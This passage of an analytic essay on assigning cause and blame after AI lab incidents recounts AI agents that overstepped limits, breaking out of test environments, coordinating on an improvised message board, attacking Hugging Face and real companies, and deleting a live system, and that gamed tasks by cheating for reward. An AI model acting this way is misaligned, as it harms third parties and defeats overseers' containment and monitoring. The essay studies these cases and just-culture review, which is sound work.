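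OpenAI is more careful about how the behaviour arose. It has records of cheating that earned a high reward in training, and writes that this "may have contributed" to what the main model did in July. It "believes" that the improvised messaging began as a spillover from training agents to work together, and says that rewarding this habit "likely" made the message board a more obvious idea. On the scale above, it is probable that training reinforced the behaviour, because similar acts appeared in training first and then became more frequent or more serious. It is only possible that the messaging began with teamwork training.

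The blog post ranks the causes more loosely. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" and the agents' refusal to give up "another key driver", and it says agents with very large amounts of reasoning "primarily" drove the incident. OpenAI has no measurement that would rank these causes. This may do little harm in a public summary, but a disciplinary panel could take "primary" as a precise term.

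OpenAI emphasised the agents' search for solutions, while METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents were already sure their own task was impossible. They could produce the code that counted as proof of success, but thought the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the code, so they could have submitted it and passed.

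OpenAI's blog post also describes this mistake, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis, but it still affects what a lab would test next. If the agents were looking for answers, the obvious experiment is to block their access to the answers. If they misunderstood the scoring, the lab could explain it to them accurately and see whether their behaviour changes, although this might just make cheating easier.

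OpenAI's monitors, AI systems that read the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. OpenAI's boldest claim is that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. Since the break-in began on 11 July and the alert that OpenAI acted on came on 19 July, that would have meant more than a week's extra warning.

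The current system's success on this incident may overstate how well it works. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had already been used to improve it. A fairer test would use a different incident and also count false alarms.

A page also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. On 27 June an alert reached responders, who found the message board, but the run continued. On 5 July staff responded vigorously but resumed testing two days later. It is plausible that a monitor would have paged someone, but only possible that the page would have stopped the break-in.

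### Why 47 times as likely is not proof

One of OpenAI's figures seems to be a complete explanation of the incident. Before the incident, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

To see how strong this association is, let *d* be the number of different tasks that agents discussed. Then 0.93*d* of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*d* from the other 700. The ratio of the two rates is:

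(0.93*d* ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07*d* ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The unknown *d* cancels out, but because the 93% is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 44 to 51. Agents can have discussed at most 198 unsolved tasks, so at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, or 2%, came up.

The figure does not show that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by deleting 198 tasks.

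It measures discussion, and an agent could discuss its task on the board without attacking anyone. An agent with an unsolved task may also have longer to find the board, because it can carry on until its allowance runs out, while one that solves its task can stop. Since participation rose with reasoning effort, some of the 47 may reflect how long agents worked rather than the nature of their tasks. A rate per hour of work would probably be lower, but OpenAI did not publish one.

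Also, some of the 198 unsolved tasks may have been possible but very hard. If difficulty drove agents to cheat, then with these tasks removed, agents might have started cheating on the next hardest ones.

METR's figures suggest that having an unsolved task was far from enough to make an agent use the main board. METR reported that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the board. If there were 20,000 agents, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one. Even if every agent on the board came from that group, nearly three quarters of the group never used it. This calculation is rough, because the agents ran on several models and OpenAI may not have spread them evenly. METR can't settle the question, because it analysed only agents that had used the board at some point.

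The 198 tasks were not necessary for the behaviour to start, either. The first message in May came from an agent in a training run that needed a missing file and had no connection to ExploitGym. Other agents joined once a board existed. METR found that more than 90% of 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined the attack. A single agent with a solvable but difficult task might have been enough to start the process.

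The unsolved tasks probably contributed to the break-in. The agent that started the main board in July had an unsolved task and was asking for help with it, and many other agents discussed ways to get a passing score on tasks they thought impossible. This evidence supports a grade of "probable" for the tasks' contribution, but it doesn't establish that the break-in would not have happened without them.

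OpenAI could have gathered stronger evidence by running the test again in a sealed environment with and without the 198 tasks, giving the agents the same allowance each time. A third version could have kept the tasks but let agents report them as impossible without losing anything. But the main model was no longer available to researchers, and results from another model would be weaker evidence.

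### Alignment, security or incident response

If OpenAI had to name one thing that failed, it could make a case for alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developer intends. Agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and did it anyway, although some refused. Earlier episodes in May and June involved other runs and tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the description in OpenAI's technical report of the incident as "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. However, the effect of ChatGPT's normal instructions suggests that alignment depends heavily on the setting.

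A security specialist might answer that a test environment exists to contain models that misbehave. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all used one internal service that, as METR understood it, was not designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI has since restricted such access. But an earlier repair had failed when the agents exploited weaknesses it did not cover and reached the internet again, about two days after the rebuilt service went live. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

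The case that poor incident response was a cause rests on the warnings in May, June and early July. OpenAI accepts in its blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated these warnings contributed to the incident, and it has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run. But stopping the run of 27 June might only have delayed the incident. The response on 5 July was quick, but it failed because the team repaired a security hole without understanding the behaviour that had exposed it.

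OpenAI names all three as contributing causes, which is the most defensible position. The three causes also affected each other. According to the technical report, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. If the team that noticed the activity in May had got the training stopped, the model might never have learned some of what it did later. If so, part of the alignment failure began as a failure of incident response, but nobody has tested this possibility.

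The choice between these readings also affects who is suspected. A failure of alignment points to training decisions by many teams, a failure of security to whoever designed the test environment, and a failure of response to the people on call. Evidence about the people on call is the easiest to find, because alerts have exact times and the rota lists names. The effects of training are still described with words like "believes" and "likely". An inquiry that gives most weight to the most precise evidence will tend to blame on-call staff, even if their part in the outcome was small.

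OpenAI is now changing its training, security and response procedures at the same time, which is prudent after a serious incident. The Decoder reports that one of METR's questions for a root-cause inquiry is whether the developer's planned measures would reliably address the root causes. If similar incidents stop, OpenAI may have trouble telling which change was responsible.

Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same moment early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Until someone finds out, OpenAI cannot credit any safeguard with slowing the attack at that point.

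### A case where the lab found the cause

In August 2025 some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports three faults, all in the software that runs the model for users.

The earliest fault began on 5 August and sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change on 29 August made it much worse. At its peak two days later, it affected 16%. A change on 25 August introduced another fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed that change on 2 September. The last fault came from new code meant to improve how Claude picks each word. The code exposed a hidden error in a compiler, which sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

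Anthropic's findings on the compiler error are a good example of grading, although the company did not use formal grades. It confirmed that the error affected Haiku 3.5. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were "compatible with" the same error. Engineers investigated extensively but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. On the scale above, these findings might rate as established, probable and possible. Anthropic reversed the change on all three models, on Sonnet 4 only as a precaution. A mistaken sanction does far more harm than an unnecessary code reversal, so a possible cause that justifies reversing code is nowhere near enough to justify a dismissal.

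This investigation was also difficult. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the compiler error came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic announced the root causes in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

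But unlike OpenAI's investigators, the engineers could trace each fault to a change with a known date, reverse that change and see what happened. They also wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler error. A lab has no comparable way to switch off one thing a model learned in training.

Even so, Anthropic had misjudged part of the cause once before. In December 2024 its engineers noticed a related problem and added a temporary workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler error.

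### Writing a finding of "cause not established"

Readers may take "cause not established" to mean that nothing went wrong, or that the lab is hiding something. The finding will be more credible if it includes what the investigators do know, what they tried, and what would make them look again. For Dana's incident, with invented figures, it might read:

> On Thursday, between 14:10 and 14:25, a model under test copied 212 files to a server outside the company. We confirmed this from the test machine's log. The network had two openings at the time. One was more than a year old, and the engineer who maintains the environment had made the other on Monday with her team lead's approval. We have not established which one the model used, because the traffic records expired before we could copy them. When we ran the same task in a sealed copy of the network, the model sent files out in 11 of 200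 runs with only the older opening, 9 of 200 with only the newer one, and 12 of 200 with both. Either opening was enough, so closing just one would probably not have made the incident much less likely. We have also not established why the model sent the files. Its written reasoning refers to making a backup, but we could not test whether anything in its training encouraged this. Nobody should cite this finding as evidence that Monday's change did or did not cause the incident. We have made no judgement about anyone's conduct. We will reopen the question if the owner of the outside server gives us its traffic records, or if the training team can repeat the behaviour with a modified model.

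## Whom AI developers have blamed, and what followed

Developers often say who was at fault in their first public statement about an incident, and that statement is usually less careful than the finding about Dana's network. Since 2024, developers have blamed employees, an outside testing firm, users and their own procedures, and they have disagreed about how much to blame the model. The developer explaining an incident usually holds most of the evidence, and it has a reputation to protect.

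### Employees at xAI and ByteDance

Elon Musk's company xAI makes a chatbot called Grok, which follows standing instructions from the developer, known as a system prompt. In February 2025 users found a line in the prompt that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, replied on X that an employee had "pushed the change without asking". He also said that the employee came from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Reason, 2025).

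Explaining this incident requires no theory of the model, because anyone could read the instruction and see what it would do. It is harder to tell whether the employee broke a rule. Babuschkin wished the employee had asked for confirmation first, but he did not say that any rule required it. He also said the employee made the change "because they thought it would help" (The Decoder, 2025). By his account, this was a good-faith mistake at a company where one person could change Grok's instructions for everyone. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, summarised him as blaming a "rogue employee", which is harsher than his own description.

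Babuschkin didn't name the employee, but he mentioned one of the employee's former employers. That may have been enough for colleagues to identify the person, and the detail had no bearing on what was wrong with the change.

Three months later, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". If so, xAI had better grounds for discipline than in February, because this time somebody had bypassed a control.

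Gizmodo noticed that xAI strongly suggested an insider had changed Grok's prompt without plainly saying so. Other outlets went further. A CNN report carried by WSVN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) stated that an employee had made the change. An employee probably did, since xAI promised new checks on what its employees could do to the prompt. A company that can date an edit to within minutes can usually tell which account made it, but xAI did not identify anyone or explain how the person avoided the review. It also did not say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

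In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model's training (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). According to Futurism, the company did not name the intern publicly but informed the intern's school and an industry body. Fortune (2024) noted that interns often become scapegoats but suggested that this one may have done real damage.

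Unlike xAI in February, ByteDance alleged an intent to do harm, which would be punishable even under a lenient just-culture policy. Outsiders cannot test the allegation because the company did not release the code or the logs with its announcement. It also disputed online rumours about its losses, calling them "seriously exaggerated".

Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If this second-hand account is true, deliberate sabotage looked for a while like an ordinary technical problem, so an inquiry that starts with an unknown cause should not rule out intent too early.

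### One testing firm and four labs

Several incidents that came to light in 2026 involved capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security firm, ran such tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In some tests, the models had internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into real organisations.

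Irregular maintains that the labs' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue. If so, the labs described it in noticeably different ways:

- Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.
- OpenAI also cited a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.
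- Anthropic wrote of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, mentioned changes that its "training partner" had made to its testing, as quoted in Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*.

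If the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies, rather than a misconfiguration that one company could have made by itself, somebody at the lab may have failed to say what the test required or to check what Irregular had built. The written specification for each test and any record of who had agreed to check the network would probably settle this, but the companies' statements contain neither.

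Irregular's account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, partly supports Anthropic's version. The firm plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings". It also explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so the engineer who saw an open connection may not have thought it was a mistake.

Most of Irregular's account concerns one test, in which its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real domain. The firm attributes this to "human oversight". It says it normally checks such names, but that this domain was not widely known. It also warns that new domains can appear after a test is written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that these are different explanations and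 that only one can be the actual cause.

Woodward overstates this a little, since an engineer can miss a domain partly because it is obscure. But he is right that the firm should say whether the domain existed when its engineers chose the name. If it did, someone could ask how thorough their check was, but if it was registered later, they had nothing to find and the fault lay in never repeating the check. In either case, the name clash could not cause harm until the models had internet access.

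Woodward also criticised the lack of dates and named owners for the repairs. Naming an owner makes someone responsible for a repair without necessarily blaming them for the incident. The Record also complained that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties had been notified, but this seems mistaken, since Irregular said in its post that they had.

Blaming the testing firm leaves much of the labs' own conduct unexamined. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the labs had not monitored their models in real time. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment, its detection of unusual behaviour, and its "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails" during tests. The question about governance is the most useful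 for an inquiry into conduct, because a contractor's network mistake does not explain who at Meta agreed to test a model with fewer safeguards, or what that person had been told about the network. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about its own role. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them, across three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It accepted that either company could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the tests live or read the records more thoroughly. It cited a blameless post-mortem culture and said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

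This is a good attitude for making repairs, because it stops each company from waiting for the other. But the words "as if" mean that Anthropic accepted a duty to fix things without finding that its staff had been careless, so that sentence would not be fair grounds for disciplining an employee.

Google disclosed the least. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Irregular says the firm told all the affected labs about the problem in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them, and said it had notified authorities.

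Google argued that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety measures had worked, and Gemini had stopped each time it identified the company as real. But Gemini had already used guessed or exposed passwords to get in, so stopping only limited the damage. Google's account also credits Gemini for stopping and assigns the changes to the contractor, which leaves no decision by Google's own staff to examine.

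### User error or a bad process

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in December 2025, interrupting one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

Amazon may well be right about the access controls. They explain how Kiro was able to delete the system, but not why it chose to, and a human engineer with the same access might have chosen differently. Amazon also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This sensible change suggests that the earlier process was at fault as well as the user.

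At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, in a routine release. The company described this as a packaging problem caused by human error. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on X that such mistakes are never an individual's fault, and blamed the process, the culture or the infrastructure instead.

Both companies described human slips, but Amazon's wording implies that a user was at fault, while Cherny's implies that nobody was. Cherny's approach is the better starting point for a slip in a manual step, because anyone on the team might have made the same mistake. But never blaming anyone would be too generous as a rule for every incident, because it would also protect someone who knowingly avoided a review or sabotaged a training run.

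### Whether to blame the model

Headlines about these incidents often described agents that had "gone rogue". This phrase arguably hides what people did. In the Irregular tests, people switched off the usual safeguards, wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and failed to watch what happened next. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) concluded that the details of Google's case pointed to human error. The term "rogue agent", like "rogue employee", also suggests that the fault lay with one member of an otherwise sound organisation.

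The reply is that nobody told the models to attack real companies. According to Irregular, the models' instructions included the internal addresses of their target, and most stayed inside the simulation. Those that left it were sometimes very persistent. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its Mythos 5 model needed an email address to publish a malicious software package. It looked for a phone number to register one, tried and failed to raise money for the number, and eventually found an email provider that did not ask for a phone number. Fifteen real systems ran the package. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.

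Given similar evidence, Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model both recognised that their targets were real, but only the research model stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed. Even so, the open connection was present in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why only one model stopped.

Anthropic changed its emphasis as it learned more. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds the model in a test. By 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then Anthropic was also considering a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,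 in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had given it access on purpose, so nobody could blame an accidental connection.

Anthropic was still investigating, and this attribution may change again. A lab that had disciplined someone based on the July account would have acted on a view of the model's role that it revised within five weeks.

Even when a developer blames the model, people are part of the explanation because they built its training. Anthropic suspected that training tasks which reward cheating had contributed to the behaviour in these incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, misbehaving more than it had before the training. This is good evidence that such training can produce similar behaviour, but it doesn't show that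 the training did so in these incidents.

Anthropic also described how flawed tasks had got into its real training. By spring 2026 it was creating tasks faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anyone investigating whether a particular reviewer was careless would also have to find out how many warnings that reviewer had to get through and who had set the pace.

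Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. The models did things that no person directed, and people made choices that raised the risk of this. Even if the model was not a moral agent, the engineer closest to the incident is not automatically to blame. A lab that wants to blame a person still has to identify the choice that person made and show what they knew at the time.

### What the companies made public

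The table covers sanctions that the companies announced or that news organisations reported. "None" means only that none became public.

| Incident | Stated cause | How well supported | Who was named | Sanction made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance training, 2024 | Deliberate interference | Company statement, without the evidence behind it | An intern, but not by name | Dismissal; school and industry body informed |
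| Grok, February 2025 | Employee changed the prompt without asking | Strong on the change, weak on whether it broke a rule | A former OpenAI employee, but not by name | None |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised change that avoided review | Plausible, but xAI did not explain how it happened | Nobody | None |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | User error in access controls | Amazon's own account, given in reply to a critical report | Nobody | None |
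| Claude Code leak, March 2026 | Human error in packaging | Strong, since the code was in the release | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Misunderstanding over internet access; later also faults in the models | Strong on the open connection, provisional on the models | Irregular | None |
| Meta's test, disclosed August 2026 | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular accepts the setup problem; Meta's own part is unclear | Irregular | None |
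| Google's tests, May 2026 | Model mistook real sites for part of the test | Irregular accepts the setup problem; Google gave few details | Its "training partner", Irregular | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Alignment, security and incident response | Strong on events, weaker on why the models acted | Nobody | None |

In its published accounts of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced no sanctions against anyone for causing it, and none had been publicly reported by early October 2026. The company dismissed researchers, including Tomek Korbak, but did not present the dismissals as a penalty for causing the break-in.

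OpenAI may still have punished someone without saying so publicly. Employers seldom announce a warning or a reduced bonus, and they often have good reasons to keep an employee's record private. ByteDance, for example, dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed this only in October, after posts about the incident had spread on Chinese social media, so anyone searching in September would have found no public sanction there either.

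Only one of the nine incidents in the table led to a public penalty, and the person penalized was an intern accused of acting on purpose. This is consistent with companies punishing only deliberate harm, as a just culture would recommend, but equally consistent with companies announcing a penalty only when it makes them look like the victim. A company that announces it has dismissed a saboteur looks like the victim, while one that announces it has disciplined a director for approving a risky test publicizes its own failure.

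The companies were also more willing to blame an individual when the suspected cause was a single act, such as an edit to a prompt. When the cause lay in a model's behaviour, they described contractors, procedures and training. This may be fair, since a single edit is easier to trace to one person. But it could also mean that a junior employee who changes one line is more likely to be blamed than a senior one who sets a schedule with no time for checks.

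Nine incidents are too few to settle which it is, and they are not a fair sample. They became public because users noticed something odd, journalists obtained a story or a company decided to publish. By September 2026, developers and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of others. Nobody outside the labs can calculate how often they discipline staff after an incident, or whether junior staff fare worse than their managers. To make that possible, labs would have to publish totals that included the cases in which they took no action, and state the seniority of the people involved without naming them.

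## Judging a person's conduct without relying on the outcome

A company that wants to treat a junior engineer and a director alike has to ask the same questions about both. Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have developed such questions as part of an approach called just culture. The questions concern what a person chose to do and what they knew at the time, so an investigator can often answer them even if nobody finds out what caused the harm.

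### Reason's decision tree

The psychologist James Reason (1997) looked for a middle way between punishing every mistake and promising never to punish anyone. He thought staff would not find such a promise credible, because they can tell a colleague's honest slip from a reckless act. He also described organisations that repeat whatever lowers their anxiety, whether or not it works. Dismissing someone after each incident could easily become such a habit.

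Reason's decision tree is a series of questions about a single unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend the act, and did they also intend the harm? If they intended both, it was sabotage or something close to it.
2. Had they taken an unauthorised substance? If so, a medical reason for taking it counts in their favour.
3. Did they knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? If it was, the act is a "possible reckless violation". If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
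4. Would a comparable colleague probably have acted the same way? If not, do poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference? If none of them does, the act is a "possible negligent error".
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? An act that gets this far is blameless, but a history may show that the person needs training.

In the version of Dana's case in which she skipped an approval, how much she is to blame depends on the question about procedures, not on which opening the model used. If the approval took ten minutes and she knew she needed it, she may have been reckless. If it usually took two days and her team lead wanted the software installed by evening, much of the fault lies with the procedure and the deadline.

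Reason designed the tree for acts that had contributed to an accident or a serious near miss, and Vietnam Airlines' *Just Culture decision tree for determining the culpability of unsafe acts* makes a similar assumption. But none of the five questions depends on a proven link to the harm, so a lab can drop that assumption without changing any of the answers. The lab still needs to know who did what. Reason labelled two of the tree's boxes "possible", so an act that lands in either one needs a closer look before anyone decides on a penalty.

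### The substitution test

Reason took the substitution test from the aviation specialist Neil Johnston, who gave it that name. The investigator imagines someone else in the same job, with similar qualifications and experience, and asks whether that person would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. Reason suggested asking peers of the person under investigation whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

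The test in Envision Healthcare's *Establish a Just Culture to Improve Patient Safety* is whether "any equivalently trained employee" would have done the same thing. This would clear almost everybody if "any" means "at least one", and almost nobody if it means "every". A panel should agree on wording such as "most colleagues" before it hears the case.

Peers may overestimate how well they would have acted in the same situation. Records of similar decisions are better evidence. If on-call staff let 18 of the last 20 suspicious test runs continue, someone who let the next one continue was following normal practice, even if her colleagues now say they would have stopped it.

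The obvious weakness of this test is that when a whole team shares a bad habit, every member passes. The lab should then apply the test to the manager who let the habit form, by asking whether most managers who saw the same reports would have let it continue.

### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, brought these ideas to hospital managers in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001). That primer had four categories, which Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) refers to as the "4 evils". Marx's later, better-known scheme has three. The examples here are invented.

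| Category | What it means | Response | Example in a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip, lapse or mistake that the person did not choose | Console the person and repair the system | Typing the wrong server name into a test's settings |
| At-risk behaviour | A risky choice by someone who did not see the risk, or wrongly thought it justified | Coach the person and remove whatever rewards the habit | Closing alerts unread because the last fifty were false |
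| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | Opening the network for convenience, knowing that the model had escaped twice that week |

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx said he was not content with a policy of no blame because, even before an event occurred, individuals had contributed to it "through the quality of the choices that they made". He thought the response should depend on the choice, not on how much damage followed. PSNet reports that Fairview Health Services, a Minnesota hospital group, took the same approach because staff otherwise see their leaders' decisions as inconsistent.

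Companies probably find it harder to discipline a valued engineer for a reckless act that did no harm than to forgive an honest mistake that had terrible results. This principle requires both, because if a company disciplines recklessness only when it causes harm, luck determines which reckless employees are punished.

The difference between at-risk behaviour and recklessness depends on whether the person saw the risk, which nobody else can observe directly. What people in an AI lab can be expected to know also changes quickly. In April 2026 an engineer might reasonably have assumed that agents in separate test environments could not talk to each other. Since OpenAI published its account of the message board in August, an engineer who connects such environments through a shared service can hardly claim to have assumed this. A panel therefore has to find out what people in the field knew on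 the date of the decision, as well as what this person knew.

### How knowledge of the outcome distorts judgement

Reviewers who know how things turned out will tend to answer even good questions badly. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between British and Gurkha forces, along with four possible results. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who were not told the result.

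Fischhoff called this creeping determinism, and psychologists now call it hindsight bias. In further experiments he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, or as other students who did not know it would answer. Their estimates were still too high. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the experiments with 890 people and found the bias again.

Outcome bias is a separate problem, in which a reviewer can know the exact odds a decision-maker faced and still think worse of the decision because it ended badly. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, twenty undergraduates rated a series of medical decisions on a seven-point scale. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve the patient's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients.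 Students tended to rate the same decision, made at the same odds, higher if the patient lived than if he died. Participants whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but they let outcomes affect their ratings anyway. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in a replication with 692 people.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases that had gone wrong, and changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they turned a temporary injury into a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. This study is closer to a lab's disciplinary panel than studies of students rating short stories, because the anaesthetists were experienced professionals judging their peers, as a lab's panel would be.

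Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied how people judge negligence. Some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about a quarter thought it should. Others heard parallel evidence after a flood, and more than half found the city negligent for not having paid. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

If the reviewer knows less than the decision-maker did, a bad outcome may be a sign that the decision-maker overlooked something. That is a good reason to investigate the decision, but a poor reason to find against the person once the reviewer has the same information they had.

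### Keeping the outcome from the reviewers

Since warnings do little, a lab should try to withhold the outcome from whoever judges the case. Someone else prepares a file that stops at the moment of the decision. It contains everything the employee could see, including the alerts that turned out not to matter, along with the rules then in force and the other work the employee had to handle that day. If the file contains only the alert that mattered, that selection reveals something about the outcome. The employee should be able to check the file for omissions.

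Before learning what the employee did, the reviewers read the file and write down what they would do next and how likely they think serious harm is. Like Fischhoff's students who had not read the result, they don't know the outcome, but they will still suspect that something went wrong because a lab would not convene a panel over a routine decision. The lab can reduce this suspicion by mixing the file with several others about decisions that ended harmlessly.

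None of this works very well for a famous incident. Almost every security specialist has probably heard of the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. Changing names and technical details may help a little. If reviewers still know the outcome, the lab can at least have them judge several similar decisions from the same months and check whether they treat the one linked to the incident more harshly.

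Staff can also make later reviews fairer by writing down their reasons when they make a decision. Two lines are enough: "Letting the run continue because the activity stays inside the test network. Will stop it if we see outside traffic." A reviewer can then judge that reasoning instead of relying on what the engineer remembers two months later, after learning how the incident turned out.

### The decision of 27 June 2026

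The alert of 27 June was about a port sweep, a search across a network for machines that accept connections. Intruders often start this way. After the alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an ExploitGym run did not have to stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found that agents in the run were using an internal service both as a message board and as a "network pivot", or stepping stone to other machines.

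Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the on-call staff "determined" that the run did not need to stop, but OpenAI's own word is "advised". If the staff gave advice, they may have left the decision to someone else, and OpenAI has not said publicly who that was, if anyone.

A fair assessment first excludes what the staff could not have known. The outage of 4 July, the return to the internet on 8 July and the break-in all came after the advice. The administrator accounts are a harder case because agents had created them on the evening of 26 June, before the advice. But OpenAI reports that responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, and no public evidence shows that anyone knew of one on 27 June. Agents had also downloaded a plug-in that would let them run their own commands on the service, but did not use it until 29 June.

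Nothing public suggests that anyone meant harm. The other questions are harder to answer.

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did they knowingly break a procedure? | OpenAI cites no rule that required a stop. It already had a response plan for AI safety incidents | The wording of that plan in June, and whether it covered this alert |
| Was the procedure workable? | OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a run, and is building tools to halt tests quickly | Whether on-call staff could stop the run themselves, and what a stop would have cost |
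| Would most colleagues have given the same advice? | A port sweep may look normal in a hacking test, but these agents were supposed to work alone | Their reasons, their other work that day, and how colleagues handled similar alerts |
| Was it error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness? | The staff investigated before giving advice | Whether they saw a serious risk and, if so, why they accepted it |

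Blameless post-mortems assume that everyone made the best decision that their information, constraints and incentives allowed. In *What if everybody did everything right?*, Lorin Hochstein (2024) asks how an incident could have happened if that were true. He considers this approach strictly better than searching for what people did wrong, though he admits that he is relying on his own experience. A disciplinary panel can't start from the same assumption, but it can use the question to find explanations it would otherwise miss.

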